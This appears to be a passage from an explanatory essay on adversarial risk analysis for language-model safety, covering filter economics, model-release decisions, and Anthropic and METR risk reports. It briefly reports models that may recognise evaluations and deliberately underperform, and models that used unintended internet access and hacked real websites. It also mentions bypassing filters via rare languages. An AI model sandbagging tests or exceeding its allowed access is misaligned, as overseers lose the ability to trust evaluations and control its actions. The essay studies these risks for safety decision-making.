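A defence that makes attacks less successful can make them more attractive. Suppose that β = 0.4 and that the cost is a tenth of the success probability. If a defence cuts the success probability from 0.9 to 0.3, δ* rises from 0.52 to 0.68, so sellers with a δ of 0.6 would switch from refraining to attacking. The threat of retaliation deters them less because a war of mostly unsuccessful attacks does little damage, whereas a war of successful ones ruins the market for both sellers.

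Hu also considers sellers who can choose how strong an attack to make. In the example, their most profitable success probability is 0.28, so a defence that caps it at any higher level doesn't change their attack. Hu calls this range of caps a "futile defense region". The paradox in the previous example therefore requires sellers who cannot choose a weaker attack.

This model is not ARA, because the sellers know each other's payoffs and see each other's attacks, and the search engine's operator makes no decision in the game. Hu acknowledges that real sellers usually see only public signs such as rankings and traffic. An ARA version would begin with the operator's choice of defence and put distributions on the sellers' costs, success rates and patience. Hu collects some figures that could help set these distributions. In published experiments, direct manipulation succeeded in roughly 95% to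 100% of trials in some settings, while attacks through external pages succeeded in at most about 25%. Running the models in one set of experiments cost between $15 and $450.

### Attacks that nobody listed

Full applications of ARA to language models are rare. In their 2020 review, Rios Insua and colleagues listed AI-generated fake text as a subject for future work, and Camacho and colleagues discuss ChatGPT's risks but use cars for their example. A full application would need a developer's decision, distributions over attackers' payoffs and beliefs, a simulated forecast of attackers' choices, and a defence chosen against that forecast. The decision could in principle concern anything that attackers respond to, such as a new filter or a release date.

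One obstacle is that an attacker may have too many options to list. A spammer who may add one of 54 words has at most 55 choices, including leaving the message alone. Without that limit, the spammer could change which of those words the message contains in 2⁵⁴ ways, or about 18 quadrillion, and a person writing to a chatbot has far more options. An analyst can group attacks into a few types, such as asking directly, copying a published jailbreak or hiring an expert, but she then has to estimate a success rate for each type and may have missed one.

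Missing one can lead to a large error in the forecast. Suppose the company in the filter example overlooks that an attacker could make the request in a rare language. This has a cost of 2 and succeeds with probability 0.15, with or without the filter. Without the filter, no attacker would do this, because a direct request costs less and works more often. With the filter, the rare language is the best choice for anyone with a gain above 13.3. Two-thirds of attackers use it, and the expected harm is 0.667 × 0.15 × 100 = 10, four times the company's forecast. The filter's benefit is 7.5, half of what the company expected. Testing direct requests would not have revealed the error, because the forecast is correct for them.

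### Guessed payoffs and cheap attempts

Spammers and fraudsters mostly want money, so an analyst can estimate their payoffs from what stolen data or a successful scam brings in. People attack chatbots for other reasons too, including curiosity, status among other users and the wish to hurt someone. Experts have to guess how common each of these motives is and how much attackers value satisfying it.

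A wrong guess does not always affect the decision. If the attacker's gain is uniform between 0 and any maximum of at least 20, the filter's benefit is 15. The shape of the distribution can matter more. If nine in ten potential attackers would gain 10 and the rest 100, all of them attack without the filter and only those who would gain 100 attack with it, so the benefit is 19.5. If everyone would gain only 4, nobody attacks with or without the filter, so its benefit is 0.

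The cost of an attempt is easier to observe, and for chatbots it is often close to zero. If an attempt costs 0.1 instead of 1, attackers try 95% of the time even with the filter, and the expected harm is 4.75, almost the same as under constant attack. ARA therefore adds little when attempts cost almost nothing, unless the defence raises their cost, for instance by suspending accounts. Attackers may also be able to repeat an attempt until it works. In the original example, this would raise the expected harm to 87.5 without the filter and 50 with it, because everyone who starts an attack eventually succeeds.

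### Attackers who learn

An attacker who finds a wording that works can publish it, which immediately changes other attackers' success rates and costs. A forecast based on data from before publication is then out of date, and treating attackers as independent understates the chance of many attacks suddenly succeeding together.

Rios Insua and colleagues suggest starting with several models of the opponent and updating each model's probability after every action. They use the game of chicken, in which each player does best by standing firm while the other gives way, to show the value of tracking an opponent. A learning program that counted its opponent's past choices got its best outcome, whereas two programs that ignored each other's choices did poorly.

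The company in the filter example could update its beliefs in the same way if it could see what every potential attacker did. Suppose potential attackers would attack 50% of the time if they knew about the filter and 87.5% of the time if they didn't, and the company initially considers both cases equally likely. If 8 of 10 potential attackers attack, the probability that they don't know about the filter rises from 50% to 85%. But a company sees at most the eight attempts, not the two people who decided against trying, so it cannot tell 8 out of 10 from 8 out of 16 without a separate estimate of how many people considered an attack. It also has to recognise the attempts, and the successful ones are often those that its filter missed.

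### Simulating every possible sender

The amount of simulation needed depends on how the defender uses the forecast. The spam filter needs a new forecast for every message. With 1,000 simulated spammers for each of 21 possible originals, one email requires 21,000 simulated choices. If an attacker can replace any one token in a 100-token prompt with another from a vocabulary of 50,000, the prompt could have come from about five million originals. Simulating 1,000 attackers for each original would require five billion choices for a single prompt.

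Naveiro and colleagues reduced the computation by sampling the possible originals. Using half of them typically halved the running time and lowered accuracy only from 91.9% to 90.5%. Using a tenth lowered it to 84.1%, which was still better than the ordinary filter under attack. Reductions of this size would make little difference with five billion choices. For large networks, the alternative is to simulate attacks during training and then run the finished model as usual, as Gallego and colleagues did for images.

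A decision that a company makes once takes much less computation to analyse. Camacho and colleagues evaluated all 12 combinations of defences in about ten minutes on a laptop. For a chatbot, most of the effort would go into the red-teaming needed to estimate success rates, which the company would probably want anyway. ARA is therefore more practical for deciding which protections to buy than for judging individual prompts.

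### Comparing several models of the attacker

Proponents of ARA accept that its inputs are uncertain. Banks and colleagues write that approximate knowledge is enough for many applications, and that every version of the method takes significant effort. Camacho and colleagues admit that their framework is technical and demands intensive modelling, but argue that the values at stake justify the effort. They expect the work to become easier as analysts reuse blocks and distributions from earlier cases. An analyst who assumes a fixed attack rate or constant attack is also guessing about the attacker, perhaps without realising it.

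Sensitivity analysis is the main answer to the objection that modelling an attacker is guesswork. The analyst repeats the calculation with different models of the attacker and checks whether the best decision changes. In the filter example, the benefit is 15 if attackers respond to the filter, 13.1 if they don't notice it, 15 if they always attack, and 10 if the most any attacker could gain is 10 instead of 40. A company that could buy the filter for 9 should do so in all four cases, so it doesn't need to decide which model is right.

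The published sensitivity analyses cover less than this. Naveiro and colleagues tested the attacker model by varying what the spammers believed. In the result that Camacho and colleagues report in detail, the best combination of defences stayed the same over a wide range of values for the rental company's own aversion to risk. That is little evidence of what would happen if the terrorists or the gang had other aims.

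Sensitivity analysis also covers only the attackers that someone has thought to include. At a price of 9, the filter is worth buying in all four cases above, but not if people can switch to a rare language, because its benefit is then only 7.5. Before buying it, the company would learn more by paying a red team to look for ways round the filter than by refining its estimate of what attackers would gain.

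## Deciding whether to release a model

Before a company chooses a filter for its chatbot, it has to decide whether to release the model at all. That decision needs the same kind of calculation with larger numbers. Suppose release would bring a benefit of 10 and a disaster would cause a loss of 1,000, measured in the same units. The company's analysts put the probability p of a disaster between 0.0001 and 0.015. Their prior mean, the average of p weighted by their beliefs, is 0.005. If the company holds the model back, it gains and loses nothing.

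### Three rules and two answers

The expected loss from release is 1,000p − 10, so release is worthwhile if p is below 0.01. The analysts' range for p includes values above and below 0.01.

| Option | Loss if p = 0.0001 | Loss if p = 0.015 | Loss at the prior mean | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | −9.9 | 5 | −5 | 5 | 5 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.9 |

Under the Bayes rule, the company releases the model, because the expected loss is −5 if it does and 0 if it holds the model back. Under the minimax rule, it holds the model back, because release could have an expected loss of 5. Under minimax regret, it releases the model, because its largest regret is 5 if it does and 9.9 if it doesn't.

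In the table, each value of p is a state of the world. If the analysts used only two states, "disaster" and "no disaster", the largest regret would be 990 for release and 10 for holding back, so minimax regret would also favour holding back. This would be true even if the chance of a disaster were one in a billion, because the rule does not use the probability of each state.

The choice of rule matters only when the range includes the break-even value of 0.01. Under all three rules, the company would release the model if the whole range were below 0.01 and hold it back if the whole range were above. Minimax regret is also sensitive to how far the range extends. If the upper end rose from 0.015 to 0.02 and the mean stayed the same, a company using this rule would switch to holding the model back.

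### Disagreements about evidence and values

People who prefer different rules often disagree about the evidence. Someone who uses the Bayes rule trusts the analysts' average of 0.005, while someone who uses either minimax rule may think the evidence justifies only a range.

People who reject the average as a criterion can still disagree about values, in particular about whether a missed benefit counts as a loss. Under plain minimax it does not, so the company would hold the model back even if the benefit were 14. Minimax regret includes missed benefits, so it suits someone who thinks that withholding a useful medical assistant also harms people.

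A dispute about values can also arise under the Bayes rule. If the loss from a disaster were 2,500 instead of 1,000, the expected loss from release at the prior mean would be 2.5, and the company should not release the model. The decision also depends on whose losses count. If the company would go bankrupt after paying 100 of the 1,000, its own expected loss from release is at most 1.5 − 10 = −8.5, and it would release under any of the rules. The other 900 would fall on people who had no part in the decision.

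Developers also have to decide which risk to count. Anthropic's *Risk Report: February 2026* distinguishes the marginal risk that the company's systems add to the risk from other developers from the absolute risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. The two can differ greatly. Suppose two companies release models, either of which would be enough to help the same group cause a disaster with probability 0.015. Neither company could lower that probability by withdrawing only its own model, so each has a marginal risk of zero.

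### When another test is worth its cost

A test has value for a release decision only if some result would change the decision. If the analysts were sure that p was between 0.004 and 0.006, the company would release whatever a further test showed, so it should not pay for one.

Suppose instead that p is either 0.0001 or 0.015. A mean of 0.005 then implies a 33% chance of the higher value. A perfect test would stop the release in that case and avoid a loss of 5, so it is worth about 1.6 on average. Suppose an imperfect test raises an alarm 80% of the time when p is high and 10% of the time when it is low. If the company releases the model only if there is no alarm, it avoids an average loss of 1.315 and gives up an average benefit of 0.664 to false alarms. The test is worth the difference, about 0.65.

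A test can become worthless if the model recognises it. If the model behaves well enough under test to halve the detection rate to 40%, the avoided loss falls to 0.658, slightly less than the loss from false alarms, and the company would do best to release the model even after an alarm. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic considers it possible that models recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, and that they could deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities.

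The value of the 80% test depends on the decision rule. The test reduces minimax regret from 5 to 1, so it is worth up to 4 to a company that uses that rule. Under plain minimax it is worth nothing, because it has a one-in-five chance of missing the higher risk, and release therefore still has a worst-case expected loss of 1.

Delay also reduces the value of testing. Suppose the model would be in use for a year, with benefit and risk both building up evenly. A one-month test leaves eleven-twelfths of the year, so the expected net benefit is 5.65 × 11/12 = 5.18, compared with 5 for immediate release. A two-month test reduces it to 4.71, so the company would do better to release immediately.

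These calculations assume that the analysts know how the test performs when the risk is high. They cannot measure this directly, because a release is a single event. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 independent trial releases without a disaster to bring the upper bound on p down to 1%, and evaluators cannot run such trials. They have to estimate p from things they can test, such as how often the model complies with a dangerous request, and from judgments about what would happen next.

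### Faults, buyers and competitors

The company has so far faced no rivals, but Soyer, Ruggeri and colleagues (2025) include them in *An adversarial risk analysis framework for software release decision support*. Their framework helps the developer of an AI system decide when to release it, given competition, several kinds of cost, and uncertainty about the system's remaining faults. The agents are producers and buyers, and the developer uses ARA to forecast what the others will do. They illustrate the framework with an example and discuss extensions to several producers and several buyers.

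A calculation with made-up numbers, not taken from the paper, shows why the competitor matters. Suppose a product has sales worth 20 and four undiscovered faults, each of which would cost the producer 3 after release. Releasing it immediately would earn the producer 20 − 12 = 8. Three more months of testing would cost 1 and remove two of the faults. The producer would then earn 20 − 6 − 1 = 13 if no competitor released first, but only 10 − 6 − 1 = 3 if one did and took half the sales. Waiting therefore has the higher expected profit if the chance of a competitor doing so is below 50%. To estimate that chance, the producer has to consider how many faults the competitor thinks its own product has and how worried it is about releasing second.

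For a language model, the developer would need to forecast risk over the queries that people will send, including the rare ones, rather than count faults. A programmer who finds and repairs a fault in ordinary software can count one fewer. But a language model has a probability of harmful output for each query, and training that lowers the probability for some queries may raise it for others.

The developer would also need to model a third type of agent, the attacker, whose chances of success depend on which model is on the market and what safeguards it has. This would add to an already large set of inputs. According to *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021), an ARA model grows exponentially, and the model of the adversary's own decision typically does too. If four companies each decide in three successive quarters whether to release or wait, there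 are 2¹² = 4,096 combinations of choices, not counting those of buyers or attackers.

A model that is held back still carries risk if the developer uses it internally. Anthropic deployed Claude Opus 4.6 within the company before releasing it. Its next risk assessment covered a more capable system, "Model 2", which Zvi Mowshowitz describes as internal-only in the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The evaluation organisation METR examined this kind of risk in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In the release example, suppose that internal use carries a third of the risk and, for simplicity, none of the benefit. Holding back then has an expected loss of 5 if p is 0.015, the same as release, and the two options now tie under the minimax rule.

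### The case against putting a number on disaster

Gutfraind and Bier would object to starting from a probability of disaster, as the example does. They accept that probabilistic risk assessment, which adds up frequency times consequence over a list of events, is useful when people know which outcomes they fear and mainly lack the probabilities. They consider it impractical for systems built on language models, because the list is never complete and adversaries adapt to the defences they meet.

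Other fields face the same difficulty and reduce risks that they cannot measure. Engineers build a lift to carry more than the expected load, so they do not have to predict exactly how people will use it. Gutfraind and Bier draw on a catalogue of over 100 such strategies, mostly qualitative, in five overlapping groups:

| Group | Examples | Possible use with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Safety margins, layered defences, fail-safe design | Several different filters on inputs and outputs; handing over to a person when something looks wrong |
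| Reactive | Early warning, incident-response teams | Detecting unusual activity and containing it |
| Formal | Fault trees, checklists, scenario analysis | Working through possible failures before launch |
| Against adversaries | Deception, randomisation, decoys | Giving attackers fewer ways in; separating users from sensitive data |
| Multi-stage | Research, hedging, successive prototypes | Controlled trials before a wider release |

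Gutfraind and Bier would choose among safety strategies by asking how much harm a failure could do, what resources the project has, and whether anyone is likely to attack it. For a simple reporting tool that only trained staff use, access control and fail-safe design are usually enough. A complex or valuable system justifies spending on monitoring, containment and a systematic search for hazards. They also asked a language model to match strategies to the parts of a project. Most of its suggestions were infeasible or too complicated, but some gave the engineer useful ideas.

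Extending the release example shows why this approach is attractive. Suppose that a safeguard adds 1 to the loss and halves the probability of disaster, whatever that probability is. Release with the safeguard has an expected loss of −6.5 at the prior mean and −1.5 if p is 0.015, and its largest regret is 0.95. This option is best under all three rules, so people who disagree about p and about the right rule can still agree to release with the safeguard.

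There is little direct evidence for the catalogue, however. Gutfraind and Bier cite one project, which tried to reduce false statements by a system that answers questions from a knowledge base. Of the strategies in the catalogue, 15% were new to the project and looked highly promising, and the team had already considered or used another 31%. These figures measure how promising the strategies seemed, not how many errors they prevented. Gutfraind also co-wrote the study of that project. The study did not consider attackers, although adaptive adversaries are a large part of the case against probabilities.

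Gutfraind and Bier also acknowledge that qualitative strategies are best where data and experience are scarce, and that probabilistic methods may reduce risk at a lower cost as data accumulate. They add that overlapping safety systems increase expense and complexity, and can create new ways to fail, as they did in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Engineers deal with this by refining the combination of systems over several prototypes.

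Deciding how much protection is enough also requires measuring whether the filters fail on the same attacks. If three filters each miss 10% of attacks independently, one attack in 1,000 gets past all of them, but if the same wording defeats all three, one in ten does. The assumption that the safeguard halves the risk also needs evidence. The catalogue itself includes game theory and choosing actions by their estimated probabilities, so the disagreement with decision analysts is partly about what to try first.

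### How a developer and its reviewers describe risk

Anthropic's published assessments fall between the two approaches, because they are structured like probabilistic assessments but state their conclusions in words. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its own models "very low but not negligible", the risk from automated research "very low", and the risk from novel chemical or biological weapons low but with substantial uncertainty. It concluded that its development and deployment of AI passed a societal cost-benefit test because this work kept the company in a position to do beneficial work. The summary of findings gives neither a probability of catastrophe nor a value for the benefits.

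Anthropic's *Risk Report: August 2026* argues more formally about misalignment, which roughly means that a model acts in ways its developers would reject. As Mowshowitz describes it, Anthropic divides the risk into types and treats each as a product of three factors: the probability that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that nobody prevents. It grades these factors in words. For example, it rates severe, widespread and so far unknown misalignment as "very unlikely", and harm from it as "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Anthropic reasoned that the result was "very low" but raised the rating to "low" because of increased uncertainty.

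Probabilities expressed in words are hard to multiply. If "very unlikely" means between 0.1% and 5%, and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" means that between 20% and 50% of the harm remains, the product lies between 0.02% and 2.5%. In the release example, the low end of that range would favour release and the high end would favour holding the model back. Mowshowitz accepts the formula as an accounting identity but does not know how anyone could carry out the sum.

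Mowshowitz also rejects Anthropic's claim that its threat modelling of eight routes to catastrophe is sufficient. Gutfraind and Bier raise the same problem about lists of hazards. Anthropic relies partly on monitoring to catch what it did not foresee, but Mowshowitz points out that models in one of its evaluations had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases. The company discovered this only in a later review.

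METR reviewed the misalignment argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic had a veto over the review but removed nothing.

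Both reservations matter for the next release. If the risk is low only because the model's capabilities are limited, a more capable model could pose a higher risk, so the company cannot reuse the estimate. And a method that would rate the risk "low" whether or not it was high cannot change the decision, so its result has no value.

In an earlier review of a different part of the February assessment, METR (2026) similarly agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. That evidence rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Even if 16 randomly chosen people all gave the same answer, up to 17% of their colleagues could disagree, at 95% confidence. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion partly because there were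 no public reports, after the model's release, that the model had automated any key field. That evidence was unavailable when Anthropic was deciding whether to release the model.

### Thresholds and standards

Developers also use thresholds, which commit them in advance to act when a model reaches a certain capability. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)*, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true because a warning threshold is meant to come before the danger. But the company then has to choose between honouring a commitment that now seems unnecessary and changing the threshold. Mowshowitz would like companies to honour such commitments, but expects them to find ways to avoid doing so.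 Between its February and August assessments, Anthropic revised its thresholds for both automated AI research and novel weapons.

In established risk management, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, an organisation first sets criteria for acceptable risk, then analyses the risk and compares it with the criteria. Their survey lists unresolved problems at every stage and sorts them by whether they reflect a lack of scientific consensus, a conflict with established frameworks, or poor implementation of agreed methods. Ziosi and colleagues find that emerging safety practices for advanced AI often conflict with established frameworks or may undermine them. Like Gutfraind and Bier, they want AI developers to draw on established practice in other fields, and they point to recent proposals that adapt methods from nuclear power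 and aviation.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, thinks the field is not ready for standards. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that scientists have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, and that companies' claims are too imprecise for outsiders to verify or disprove. Cotra proposes that companies and independent investigators publish much more of the underlying evidence so that other scientists can judge the risk themselves.

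### Words in place of probabilities

Anthropic publishes many numbers, but they mostly describe test results. It uses words rather than numbers to describe the step from those results to an overall rating. It also advises other developers to report the statistical uncertainty of their safety tests, according to Ryan's article *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

There is a reasonable case for this, because a probability of 0.005 for an event that has never happened is a judgment, and printing it to three decimal places could make it look like a measurement. Readers might quote the number and forget the argument behind it. Anthropic's separate written claims also let critics such as Mowshowitz say exactly which steps they reject.

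But verbal ratings make it hard to tell whether the risk is changing. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) described the risk from the company's summer 2025 models as "very low, but not fully negligible". Four months later, the rating for sabotage by a newer model was almost identical, though the risk could have grown tenfold without a change in wording. The same words can also hide large differences in expected harm. Some readers would call both a 1 in 100 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe very low, but if the catastrophe would kill a million people, the first implies 10,000 expected deaths and the second implies 10.

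The February assessment contains one number of the kind needed to decide whether to release a model. Anthropic prioritises forms of sabotage that could raise the probability of a global catastrophe by at least 50% relative to its existing level. A 50% increase would add half a percentage point if the existing level is 1%, and five points if it is 10%. Without an estimate of that level, readers cannot weigh the increase against the benefits of release. Analysts unwilling to defend a single estimate could publish a range, and readers could then check whether it includes the break-even probability for the company's assumed benefits and losses.
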